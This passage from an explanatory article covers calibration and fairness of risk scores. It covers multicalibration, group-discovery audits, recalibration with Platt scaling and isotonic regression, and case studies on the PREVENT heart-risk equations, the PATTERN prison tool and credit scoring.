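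The algorithm always stops because each shift makes the scores more accurate. If a shift affects a share m of the population and closes a gap d, the mean squared error falls by m × d². Women are half the people in the table, so lowering their scores by 0.125 reduces the error by 0.5 × 0.125², or about 0.008. The error can't fall below zero, so the number of shifts is limited. For the same reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues can show that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, unlike fairness criteria that require equal error rates.

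The main difficulty is getting enough data. The algorithm reuses the same records, and each correction determines which bands it checks next, so it can easily start correcting chance patterns. Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of records that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues need for their guarantee, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Jessica, a contributor to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, recalls hearing theorists suggest that communicating uncertainty was easy because one could just use a multicalibrated model. She wonders how researchers are supposed to do this when their data include very many characteristics or possible outcomes.

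Computing time is the other limit. Searching a rich collection of groups for a miscalibrated one is, in general, as hard as some notoriously difficult problems in machine learning. Most methods therefore use a fixed list of groups, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that experiments with one leading method covered at most three characteristics and about 14 to 28 intersections. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* shows that measuring how far a given model is from multicalibration can take more computation than building a multicalibrated model, so an auditor may have a harder task than a developer.

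### When multicalibration helps

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets: five tables of facts about people or loans, two sets of text and two sets of images. For each dataset, they chose between 10 and 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or older people. They compared uncorrected models with the original multicalibration algorithm, a newer family of multicalibration algorithms, and ordinary recalibration, including isotonic regression, which adjusts everyone's scores with a single curve regardless of group.

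The table shows the worst group's calibration error on one of the smaller datasets, a US survey of medical spending. The measure is a smoothed version of the expected calibration error.

| Model | Uncorrected | Original algorithm | Newer algorithms | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
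| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

Multicalibration didn't significantly improve the first three models, which were already fairly well calibrated overall, but it helped the other three a great deal. The original algorithm's result is the same in every row, probably because its best setting used all the data for the correction and left none to train the model.

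The same pattern held on most of the other tabular datasets. The exception was a set of mortgage applications, where multicalibration lowered the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07 for the better models. The neural network lost about two percentage points of accuracy there, because records set aside for the correction can't also be used to train it.

Multicalibration was more useful for text and images. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six. For a language model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression reduced the error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both kinds of multicalibration algorithm reduced it only to 0.043. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying ordinary recalibration first and then checking the worst group, since multicalibration can take hours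 of tuning.

These results don't show that ordinary models are calibrated well enough for each group. In the medical-spending survey, the best uncorrected models still had a worst-group error of about 0.08, four times the tolerance of 0.02 worked out earlier for the bank. Some of that error may be due to chance, since the dataset has only about 10,000 records.

### Searching for groups nobody named

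Every method described so far requires someone to list the groups, or at least the kinds of groups, in advance. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?*, developed a test for whether any group, named or not, has scores that are off by more than a chosen tolerance. The melanoma audit by Dominique and colleagues used a test of this kind, which trains several models on part of the data to predict where the scores are wrong.

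The auditor ranks the people in the rest of the data by how wrong the models predict their scores to be, starting with the most wrong, and adds up the actual errors in that order. If the models have detected a miscalibrated group, the total rises at first and then levels off or falls.

Suppose a thousand patients all have a score of 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.05, so up to 25 percent may have the outcome. Of the first hundred in line, 35 have it, ten more than the tolerance allows. Of the other nine hundred, 180 have it, exactly as predicted. Altogether 215 patients have it, below the limit of 250, so a check on the whole population would miss the problem. The running total of outcomes minus the limit reveals the problem because it peaks at ten after the first hundred.

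A search through many models and stopping points will often find a peak by chance. To control false alarms, the auditor repeatedly simulates outcomes from scores that are off by exactly the tolerance and runs the same search on each simulation. The real peak counts as evidence only if it is higher than 95 percent of the simulated peaks. If the data are split once into training and test sets, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5 percent for any sample size. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that rotates the split so that every record is used for both training and testing. That version detects more, but its false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples.

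With a tolerance of 0.05, the test found that a model predicting unplanned readmissions to a San Francisco hospital overstated the risk for what appeared to be a small group of patients. After the score itself, the characteristic that best identified these patients was how often they had been in contact with the hospital. An auditor working from a list of protected groups would probably not have checked this. The test also found that a model for detecting toxic comments gave scores that were too low to a much larger share of the comments. After the score, the most useful characteristic for identifying those comments was whether they concerned Black identity.

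The test needs far less data than multicalibration because it only has to establish that a miscalibrated group exists. But it treats the model as calibrated unless the data show otherwise, and a small sample makes miscalibration harder to detect. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than a pass under the interval rule described earlier.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes a method, called an unfairness tree, that also describes the groups it finds. The method sorts the patients by each characteristic, such as age, and compares how actual and predicted events accumulate. If patients under 60 account for 20 percent of the predicted deaths but 30 percent of the actual ones, the gap at age 60 is ten percentage points. The method then shuffles the data 500 times to estimate how large a gap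 chance would produce. If the real gap is significant, it splits the patients where the gap is widest and repeats the search in each half.

In simulations with a thousand people and correct scores, the method falsely found a difference 4.8 percent of the time. When the errors were large, raising some people's scores from about 0.40 to 0.52, it found a difference 94 percent of the time. But when the errors were a quarter as large, it identified the characteristics responsible only about 6 percent of the time. The method also compares only shares of the total, so a model that doubled everyone's predicted risk would produce no splits, and the auditor still needs an ordinary calibration check.

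Neher and Wolfson applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using data on 30,510 patients from a trial in the early 1990s. All six had similar overall performance. For one of the more detailed models, the tree found 5,013 patients outside the United States whose predicted risk was too low on average. They had no earlier cardiovascular disease and had waited longer for treatment to bring relief. It also found 5,993 American patients whose predicted risk was too high. Most of the groups combined three or more characteristics. Patterns from the data used to build the trees mostly reappeared in a separate test set, especially for groups of at least fifty patients.

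The 5 percent false-alarm limit applies to each split, not to the whole tree, so a tree with many splits is more likely to contain a false one. The method also tends to overestimate the error in each group, because it chose the group for its error. An auditor should treat a discovered group as a hypothesis and measure its calibration again on new data.

### Equally good models that disagree about a person

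Two models can pass the same checks and still give the same person very different scores. Suppose a bank has four hundred applicants, a hundred in each of four categories. Model 1 uses only whether applicants have a permanent job, and Model 2 uses only their district.

| | Share who repay | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job, north | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Permanent job, south | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
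| Temporary job, north | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Temporary job, south | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Both models are calibrated and equally accurate. If each category has the same mix of men and women, and both repay at the same rate, the models are also calibrated for men and for women. But with a threshold of 0.90, an applicant with a permanent job in the south gets a loan under Model 1 but is refused one under Model 2.

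*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows how an auditor can reduce such a disagreement. The auditor takes the people to whom one model gives substantially higher scores than the other and checks how often they have the outcome. At least one model must be wrong about them on average, so the auditor shifts that model's scores for them by the difference between its average score and the observed rate, then looks for another disagreement. As in multicalibration, each shift makes a model more accurate, so the process must end. Here the two models would eventually give 0.88 to both disputed categories, and the bank would refuse the applicant.

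The models would still be wrong about the other two categories, because they never disagreed about them. Applicants with temporary jobs in the south would keep a score of 0.76, although only 64 percent repay. The process reduces both models' squared errors but leaves neither calibrated, though both were at the start, so the auditor has to check calibration again. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct. Outcomes alone can't distinguish a world in which every day has a 50 percent chance of rain from one in which half the days, chosen at random, were certain to be wet.

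They call the amount of data required remarkably small because it doesn't depend on how complicated the models are. But by their formula, it takes millions of records to ensure that the models differ by more than 0.05 for at most a tenth of people. That figure is for the worst case, and ordinary models may need far fewer records.

Making two models agree on the probabilities can also make decisions worse. In *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) construct an example with two equally common kinds of patient, healthy and ill, where a hospital treats anyone with a score above 0.50. In one version, the first model gives healthy patients a score of 0.40 and ill patients 0.20, so the hospital treats neither and is wrong about the ill patients. The second model gives healthy patients 0.60 and ill patients 0.40. Reconciling the models raises the first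 model's scores to match the second's. This reduces the first model's squared error from 0.40 to 0.36, but the hospital now treats the healthy patients and not the ill ones, so it is wrong about both.

Du and colleagues propose instead finding people for whom the models recommend different actions, then calibrating the scores among people who would receive the same action. In tests on photographs and skin lesions, this reduced the losses from wrong decisions more than the original method did, although the researchers didn't use losses from any real decision.

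Some disagreements will remain. Roth and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours the person. Either option is practical for an institution if there are few such cases.

### Whether more groups answer Hu's objection

Hu argues that checking more groups, as multicalibration does, may make predictions more accurate, but some groups will still be miscalibrated as long as the model makes any errors. We would therefore still have to ask which group reveals Emily's chance. The bank's two models support Hu's argument, since both pass the calibration check for men and for women, but one gives an applicant 0.92 and the other gives the same applicant 0.76. The corrected score of 0.70 is right for white women aged 20, but it might change again if the records included Emily's job.

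*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. It draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek's idea that a probability always depends on how we describe the event. On that view, 0.70 is Emily's probability given her race, age and sex, and she need not have another probability that is hers alone. Hu's partial answer is that having only certain facts about a person forces a choice of group but doesn't make that choice a good one.

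Hu's objection refutes the claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for every individual, but the argument from hidden thresholds relies on a weaker claim. When a court treats a score of 8 as an 80 percent risk for women whose actual rate is 67.5 percent, it holds them to a stricter standard on average than it intends, and it could have discovered this from its own records. This is true whether or not sex is the right reference class for any particular woman. Hu also accepts that when scores are miscalibrated within groups, at least some people with the same score have different expected risks, and allows that calibration could help find other kinds of unfairness.

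Each group an auditor adds can expose another hidden threshold, so a longer list is worth having even though it will never be complete. If the auditor finds no gaps, they can say that the scores are calibrated for the groups checked, given the characteristics on record, but not that 0.70 is Emily's own chance.

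## Correcting scores that fail the check

When a group's scores fail the audit, the developer can often repair them without rebuilding the model by recalibrating them, which means adjusting them to match observed frequencies. But recalibration can't add information the model never had, so the best remedy depends on why the scores failed.

| What the auditor finds | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|
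| The scores are wrong in the same way for every group | Recalibrate everyone with one curve |
| The same score goes with different outcome rates in different groups | Recalibrate each group separately |
| Missing or badly measured inputs explain the difference | Refit the model with better variables |
| The interval for a group's error is too wide to judge | Collect more data on that group |
| The recorded outcome is a poor proxy, or the corrected scores barely distinguish people | Stop using the score for this decision |

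### Platt scaling

The computer scientist John Platt proposed the simplest common method in 1999. The developer takes records that the model did not learn from and fits a logistic curve that converts each score s into a new probability q:

ln[q / (1 − q)] = a + b × ln[s / (1 − s)].

An auditor fits the same line to measure the calibration intercept and slope. The software finds the values of a and b that make the observed outcomes most likely, and the developer then applies the formula to every future score.

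For the bank's 2,000 borrowers, a is about 1.12 and b is about 0.32. A score of 0.96 has log-odds of 3.18, so its new log-odds are 1.12 + 0.32 × 3.18, or about 2.14, which is a probability of 0.89. The other scores, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, become 0.80, 0.83 and 0.86. With a threshold of 0.90, the bank would now refuse the whole group. That is the most profitable decision it can make with this score, because borrowers at every score level repay less than 90 percent of the time. Some of them probably have a better than 90 percent chance of repaying, but the bank would need better variables to identify them.

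If there is little data, the developer can fix b at 1 and estimate only a, which shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount. Suppose the scores overstate a group's risk and the estimated shift is −0.54. A score of 0.30 has log-odds of ln(0.30 / 0.70), or −0.85. The shift lowers this to −1.39, a probability of 0.20. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of 0 and becomes 0.37.

Platt's original formula uses a model's raw output instead of its log-odds. *Improving the Finite Sample Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (2024) points out that when this output is already a probability, the method introduces errors into perfectly calibrated scores. No amount of data removes these errors, because no choice of a and b leaves the scores unchanged. In the log-odds version, setting a = 0 and b = 1 leaves them unchanged.

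The mistake is easy to miss when a developer has trained the model on an artificially balanced sample. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) explains that the scores start out so inflated that even the raw version usually improves them. A shift of −2.2 in log-odds is enough to correct the hospital model that multiplied everyone's odds by nine.

Platt also adjusted the outcomes slightly to keep small samples from producing extreme scores. If N₁ people have the outcome and N₀ don't, the curve is fitted to a target of (N₁ + 1) / (N₁ + 2) instead of 1 for those who have it, and 1 / (N₀ + 2) instead of 0 for those who don't. With 8 people who have the outcome and 40 who don't, the targets are 0.90 and 0.02. Many later users leave this step out.

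### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression doesn't assume a particular curve, only that the risk never falls as the score rises. It works as follows:

1. Sort people by score and calculate the frequency of the outcome at each score.
2. Find neighbouring scores where the higher score has the lower frequency.
3. Merge them and give everyone in the merged block its combined frequency.
4. Repeat until the frequency never falls.

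| Score | People | With the outcome | Frequency | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Here the two middle scores are out of order, so the method merges them, and 10 of the 40 people have the outcome. The corrected scores form a staircase that never goes down, and of all such staircases, this one has the smallest squared distance from the outcomes.

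Isotonic regression can fit a calibration curve of any increasing shape, but it can fit chance patterns too. If the three people with the highest scores all happen to have the outcome, it will give them a probability of 1. According to *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025), isotonic regression tends to overfit small samples, while Platt scaling may need less data when its logistic curve is roughly right but is biased when it isn't. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) notes that isotonic regression has theoretical guarantees that hold for any data distribution, while Platt scaling has none that general.

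A developer with a few hundred records on a group should therefore usually start with Platt scaling, or with a shift alone. With several thousand, it makes sense to try both and compare them on new data.

### Correcting each group separately

Suppose the model overstates risk only in group A, and the developer applies the shift of −0.54 to that group. The shift keeps the members of group A in the same order, because the corrected score always increases with the original score, so the AUC within the group doesn't change. Isotonic regression can create ties, but it never reverses the order of two people.

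Correction can change how people from different groups rank against each other. The score of a person in group A drops from 0.35 to 0.24, below that of a person in group B who has 0.30. If a support programme for high-risk people has one place left, it now goes to the person from group B. This is intended, because people in group A with an original score of 0.35 have the outcome less often than people in group B with a score of 0.30.

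Separate corrections need enough data on each group, because a correction based on few records can do harm. Overlapping groups need multicalibration. *The Effects of Multicalibration on Fairness Violations in Personalized Prediction Models* (2026) describes two warning signs in models that use group membership: a group gets worse predictions than it would from a generic model, or its members would do better by misreporting their group. The developer can check for both by testing whether any group would get better predictions from the single curve or from another group's correction.

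Developers often don't know which group each person belongs to. Vossler, Jo and colleagues note that data on race and gender are largely unavailable in many important applications, even though the law increasingly requires organisations to measure and reduce bias in areas such as housing and credit.

### Whether a correction may use group membership

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that risk scores that ignore sex overstate women's risk of reoffending, because women reoffend less often than men with similar records. A separate correction for women would remove the error. But then a man and a woman with identical records would get different scores, and a court might detain only the man, who could object that the court is punishing him for what other men do.

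Defenders of correction reply that the uncorrected score also treats people differently by group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that when people with the same score have different true risks depending on their group, decisions based on the score are systematically less justified for one group than the other. A woman detained on an uncorrected score could object that the court is detaining her because of what men do.

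A correction can be no more accurate than the recorded outcomes it is fitted to. If those outcomes are arrests, the correction carries over any bias in policing. The developer should therefore decide which outcome the score should predict, and look for variables that explain the difference in calibration between groups, before using group membership itself.

Whether scores can be corrected by group often depends first on the law. American courts review a government's explicit use of race very strictly and its use of sex somewhat less strictly. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) relates the statistical fairness criteria to these standards of review. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that universities may not explicitly consider race in admissions, which makes a correction by race legally risky for any public body.

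Using sex to correct scores is easier to defend than using race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores that took sex into account, reasoning that this made the scores more accurate. The court did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection, because the defendant had not raised that claim. In American lending, however, federal rules forbid credit-scoring systems from using race or sex. In the European Union, the Court of Justice ruled in *Test-Achats* (2011) that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, even if sex helps to predict claims.

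### From the Pooled Cohort Equations to PREVENT

American doctors have used the Pooled Cohort Equations since 2013 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years and to decide whether to offer a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The equations, which have separate versions for Black and white men and women, tend to overstate risk.

The American Heart Association replaced them with new equations called PREVENT. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, the developers used data on 3.2 million adults from 1992 to 2022, removed race, and added measures of kidney health. Doctors can also enter an index of social deprivation.

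*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the old equations in 298,276 patients. Both ranked patients about equally well in each racial and ethnic group. But the old equations had calibration slopes significantly below 1 in every group, which the study interprets as substantial overestimation, while PREVENT's slopes were close to 1. So the refit, which does not use race, improved the probabilities but not the ranking.

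PREVENT did less well elsewhere. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* compared average predicted risk with the observed rate of cardiovascular disease, using a ratio that equals 1 when the two match.

| Group | Patients | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.76 to 0.95 |
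| Asian, all together | 110,855 | 1.18 | 1.14 to 1.21 |
| Southeast Asian | 5,197 | 1.04 | 0.91 to 1.19 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 1.02 to 1.11 |
| South Asian | 9,793 | 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.18 |
| Japanese | 5,226 | 1.23 | 1.12 to 1.37 |
| Vietnamese | 8,524 | 1.23 | 1.08 to 1.38 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 1.19 to 1.40 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.24 to 1.56 |

The errors for white and Asian patients run in opposite directions, so no single shift would fix both. A single correction for Asian patients would also be too crude. Scaling all their predictions to bring their overall ratio from 1.18 to 1 would still leave Korean patients at about 1.18, and it would make predictions for Southeast Asian patients worse by moving their ratio from 1.04 to 0.88. A clinic that adopts PREVENT still needs to check it on its own patients.

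### PATTERN in American federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US government to develop a tool for scoring federal prisoners' risk of reoffending, and to review it every year. The tool, PATTERN, adds up points for age, criminal history, conduct in prison and completed programmes. It has separate versions for men and women, each with one score for any reoffending and another for violent reoffending. Eligible prisoners earn ten days of credit towards early release or transfer for every thirty days of programmes. Those who stay in the minimum or low category on both scores earn five more days.

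As of January 2026, the latest revalidation listed by the Federal Bureau of Prisons was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The general tool ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of about 0.78 for both sexes. But the same score corresponded to different rates of reoffending, defined as a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years.

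| | Men in the study | Men who reoffended | Difference from white men with the same score | Difference from white women with the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10,869 | 43.2% | | |
| Black | 14,750 | 50.0% | −6.6 points | −7.9 points |
| Hispanic | 7,514 | 42.3% | −4.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Native American | 1,421 | 72.4% | +12.5 points | +11.1 points |
| Asian | 582 | 27.7% | −9.3 points | −9.9 points |

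Only the figure for the 96 Asian women could easily be due to chance. The figures are averages over all scores, and the gaps are wider in the middle of the scale. At a score where half of white men reoffend, the study's odds ratios imply that about 42 percent of Black men and 66 percent of Native American men do.

On the violent tool, Black men reoffended 4.9 points more often than white men with the same score. Correcting both tools would therefore lower Black men's general scores but raise their violent scores. Prisoners need to be in a lower category on both tools to earn the extra credit, so fewer Black men would benefit than if the government corrected only the general tool.

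Officials have tried or considered most of the remedies. In its *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), the National Institute of Justice reported coding errors in the data behind the tool. When its consultants corrected the variables and refitted the model, 37 of the 60 weights changed, but the racial differences remained.

The 2021 review from the Office of Justice Programs calculated the point adjustments that would equalise predictions for women on the general tool. Black women's scores would fall by 6.1 points, Hispanic women's by 4.4 and Asian women's by 10.4, while Native American women's would rise by 15.9. In Route Fifty's *Criminal justice algorithms* (2022), ethicists argue that making PATTERN equally accurate for everyone might require it to consider race. But according to WUNC's *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners*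 (2022), the Justice Department warned that this could raise legal concerns and considered moving the boundaries between risk categories instead.

The attorney general moved the cutoffs between risk categories in April 2022. For women, the medium category on the general tool now starts at 39 points instead of 35. This lets more prisoners qualify for the extra credit, and the National Institute of Justice says the change reduced the tool's racial impact. Moving the cutoffs can't improve calibration, because a score of 37 still corresponds to a different rate of reoffending in each racial group.

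Better data might correct scores that fail the check. Until recently, tribal reservations reportedly didn't have to send arrest records to the national system. If Native American prisoners' histories are incomplete, PATTERN will understate their risk. Filling in the records would be fairer than adding 15.9 points to a woman's score for being Native American. The Bureau of Prisons is also working with the University of California, Berkeley, to record reconvictions, which could replace arrests as the outcome PATTERN predicts, but the 2024 review gives no date for this.

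PATTERN's reviewers have since tested another kind of refit. In *Fairness Regularized Risk Assessment Models*, Hester, Ridgeway and Labrecque (2025) chose the weights to minimise prediction error plus a penalty for differences between racial groups' calibration curves. The method uses race to choose the weights but not to score individual prisoners. It improved calibration within groups and lowered the overall AUC only from 0.78 to 0.77. AUC fell most for Hispanic prisoners, from 0.77 to 0.75.

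The penalty can produce strange weights, such as a lower risk score for a more serious criminal history. Hester and colleagues therefore required the score to rise with criminal history and fall with participation in programmes. They also note that if perfect calibration were the only aim, the model would give everyone the average rearrest rate.

### Why the corrected score needs new data

A corrected score nearly always looks well calibrated on the records used to correct it. For the bank's borrowers, isotonic regression replaces the four scores with the observed repayment rates of 0.78, 0.84, 0.87 and 0.88. On those same borrowers, the new scores have an expected calibration error of zero. But the true repayment rate at each level could easily be three percentage points higher or lower.

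Platt scaling can also make scores look better calibrated than they are. It gives nearly every person a different probability. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* cites 2019 research showing that the usual checks systematically underestimate the remaining errors in such scores, because errors within a bin can cancel out.

The developer therefore needs data on three separate groups of people: one to train the model, one to fit the correction and one to test the result. A developer who tries several corrections and keeps the one that does best on the test data needs a fourth group to test it again, because it may have done best by luck.

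The test data should also be recent. Among men released in 2014 and 2015, Black men reoffended only 0.5 points less often than white men with the same PATTERN score, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 2.1 points for those released in 2016, 3.0 in 2017 and 6.6 in 2019. A correction fitted to the 2014 and 2015 data would have left Black men's scores almost unchanged, and would have passed a test on other men released in those two years.

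## Testing how informative a calibrated score is for each group

Giving everyone in a group the group's average rate produces calibrated scores but can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose half the defendants in a group have a 10 percent chance of committing a violent offence if released, and the other half have a 50 percent chance. A score that ignores what distinguishes the two halves gives everyone 0.30, which is perfectly calibrated.

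Suppose a court detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 0.25, which means it will accept up to four detentions to prevent one violent offence. It detains the whole group, although half of them have a risk of only 0.10 and would go free if the score distinguished them from the rest. With a threshold of 0.35, the court would release everyone, including the half with a risk of 0.50.

If the records show what separates the two halves, such as previous convictions, an auditor can find the problem by checking calibration separately for people with and without convictions, but no calibration check will find the problem if that information wasn't recorded. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that the best possible prediction from a given set of variables is always calibrated, but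 a calibrated prediction may be far from the best.

### Redlining with calibrated scores

Redlining, now illegal in the United States, is the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes how a bank could do much the same with calibrated scores. The bank wants to turn away black applicants, so it scores people only by where they live. If black and white applicants from the same area repay equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups.

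The bank from the earlier examples, with its threshold of 0.90, now has a hundred applicants from each of two districts. Applicants with a good credit history have a 0.96 chance of repaying, and the others have a 0.84 chance. Within each district, good histories are equally common among black and white applicants.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80 | 20 |
| Black applicants | 20 | 80 |
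| Share with a good credit history | 75% | 25% |
| Average chance of repaying | 0.93 | 0.87 |

If the bank scores people by district alone, it lends to everyone in the north and nobody in the south, so 80 white and 20 black applicants get loans. If it uses credit histories, 65 white and 35 black applicants get loans. The bank gains 60 on average from each borrower with a good history and loses 60 on each of the others, so ignoring the histories cuts its expected profit from 6,000 to 3,000. An auditor should therefore ask why a lender ignores cheap information that would increase its profit.

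Scores may be coarse for an innocent reason. A designer who never thought of collecting credit histories would produce exactly the same scores, and the same 20 creditworthy black applicants in the south would be refused. Coarse scores can also favour a group. If the average risk among white defendants is below the detention threshold, assigning that average to every white defendant keeps them all out of jail.

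Equal error rates don't guarantee that a score is equally informative for each group either. When the researchers pooled black defendants' scores in the Broward County data until the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.57, the false positive rate for black defendants fell to that of white defendants.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's scores and their outcomes, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. Petersen and colleagues warn against using it to measure calibration, because it also depends on how well the scores separate people who have the outcome from people who don't. An auditor can split the Brier score into parts that measure calibration and separation individually.

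Let fₛ be the frequency of the outcome among people with score s, and f the frequency in the whole group. Among people with score s, the average squared difference is (s − fₛ)² + fₛ(1 − fₛ). The first term is the calibration error at that score, and the second is the variation in outcomes that remains among people with the same score. Averaging over everyone gives

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

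where

- calibration error = Σ (nₛ / n) × (s − fₛ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₛ / n) × (fₛ − f)²
- uncertainty = f × (1 − f).

Resolution measures how much the outcome rates at different scores differ from the group's average. Here are three possible scores for the defendants in the first example.

| Scores for the low-risk and high-risk halves | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Wrong decisions at a threshold of 0.25 |
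|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Half the group |
| 0.10 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 | None |
| 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 | None |

The scores in the first row would pass a calibration audit and those in the third would fail, although the third row leads to the right decision for everyone. The court would still have reason to recalibrate the third row, since at a threshold of 0.15 it would detain the low-risk half by mistake. Recalibration can fix that error, but recalibrating the scores in the first row can't produce those in the second.

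Comparing whole Brier scores between groups is misleading because uncertainty depends on the base rate. In a group where 10 percent of people offend, giving everyone a probability of 0.10 produces a Brier score of 0.09. That looks much better than the 0.17 in the table, even though giving everyone the same probability does not distinguish people who offend from people who don't. Resolution as a share of uncertainty is a more helpful measure, and it is 0 for this group and 19 percent (0.04 / 0.21) for the second row.

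Small samples also inflate resolution, which makes scores look more informative than they are. If everyone in a group has a risk of 0.20 and the auditor sorts them into ten bins of 20 people, chance differences between the bins produce an apparent resolution of about 0.007, although the true resolution is zero. The auditor can subtract the expected effect of chance, as with the corrected measure of calibration.

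### Equal epistemic value

Petersen and colleagues argue that a risk model is fair if it has similar epistemic value for every group, meaning that it is about equally useful for predicting people's true risks. They judge the model separately from any decision based on it. They say its scores should be about equally well calibrated in each group, and about equally good at separating people who will have the outcome from people who won't.

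Groups with different base rates can meet both conditions. Suppose half the defendants in a second group have a risk of 0.50 and half have a risk of 0.90, and everyone's score equals their true risk. The base rates are 0.30 in the first group and 0.70 in the second, but in both groups the scores are calibrated and the AUC is 0.74.

In practice, well-calibrated scores are often more informative for some groups than for others. The depression model that Petersen and colleagues tested was very well calibrated overall, but its AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.75 across groups. People in groups with a lower AUC tended to get scores closer to the middle, so a clinic with few places that took the highest-scoring patients first would reach them later.

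Taken literally, the standard would let a developer satisfy it by making the scores worse for the group that currently has the better ones. In *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023), Petersen, Holm and colleagues reject this "levelling down", at least in medicine, and recommend improving predictions for the groups with worse ones. People have the strongest complaint when a more informative score was available at a reasonable cost and nobody used it. That complaint doesn't depend on how well the model works for anyone else.

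### Thin credit files

Credit scores are less informative for some groups of Americans than for others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied mortgage applicants using 50 million people's credit reports. Since refused applicants have no mortgage to repay, they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. The AUC of a widely used credit score was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

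A credit file is thin if it covers few accounts or few years. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Thin files, past defaults and little variety in loan types together explained about half the gap in AUC. The rest was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that a first default may be harder to predict for people with less stable incomes.

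They also tested whether the modelling caused the gap. They built their own models from as many as 219 variables, then trained a separate model for each group or gave the smaller group more weight. Neither change narrowed the gap much.

They estimate that the random error in credit scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Making the scores equally precise could reduce the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. This figure comes from a simulation that assumes particular distributions of risk and error, so it is less certain than the measured differences in AUC.

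Random error can also look like miscalibration. In Blattner and Nelson's data, borrowers with the same credit score defaulted at different rates depending on their group, and their simulations show that random error alone could produce this pattern if the groups' true risks differ. Recalibrating each group separately would make the probabilities correct by moving the noisier group's scores closer to its average. Good borrowers with thin files would still be hard to identify, and if the group's average were below the bank's threshold, more of them might be refused.

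A better model can help more than these results suggest. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, combined a neural network with another machine-learning method and trained the combined model on the kind of information credit scores already use. They then tested it on data from two years later. The table shows the AUC for each group.

| | Conventional credit score | New model |
|---|---|---|
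| Mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Other neighbourhoods | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Lowest fifth of incomes | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Other incomes | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Under 30 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| 30 and over | 0.87 | 0.91 |

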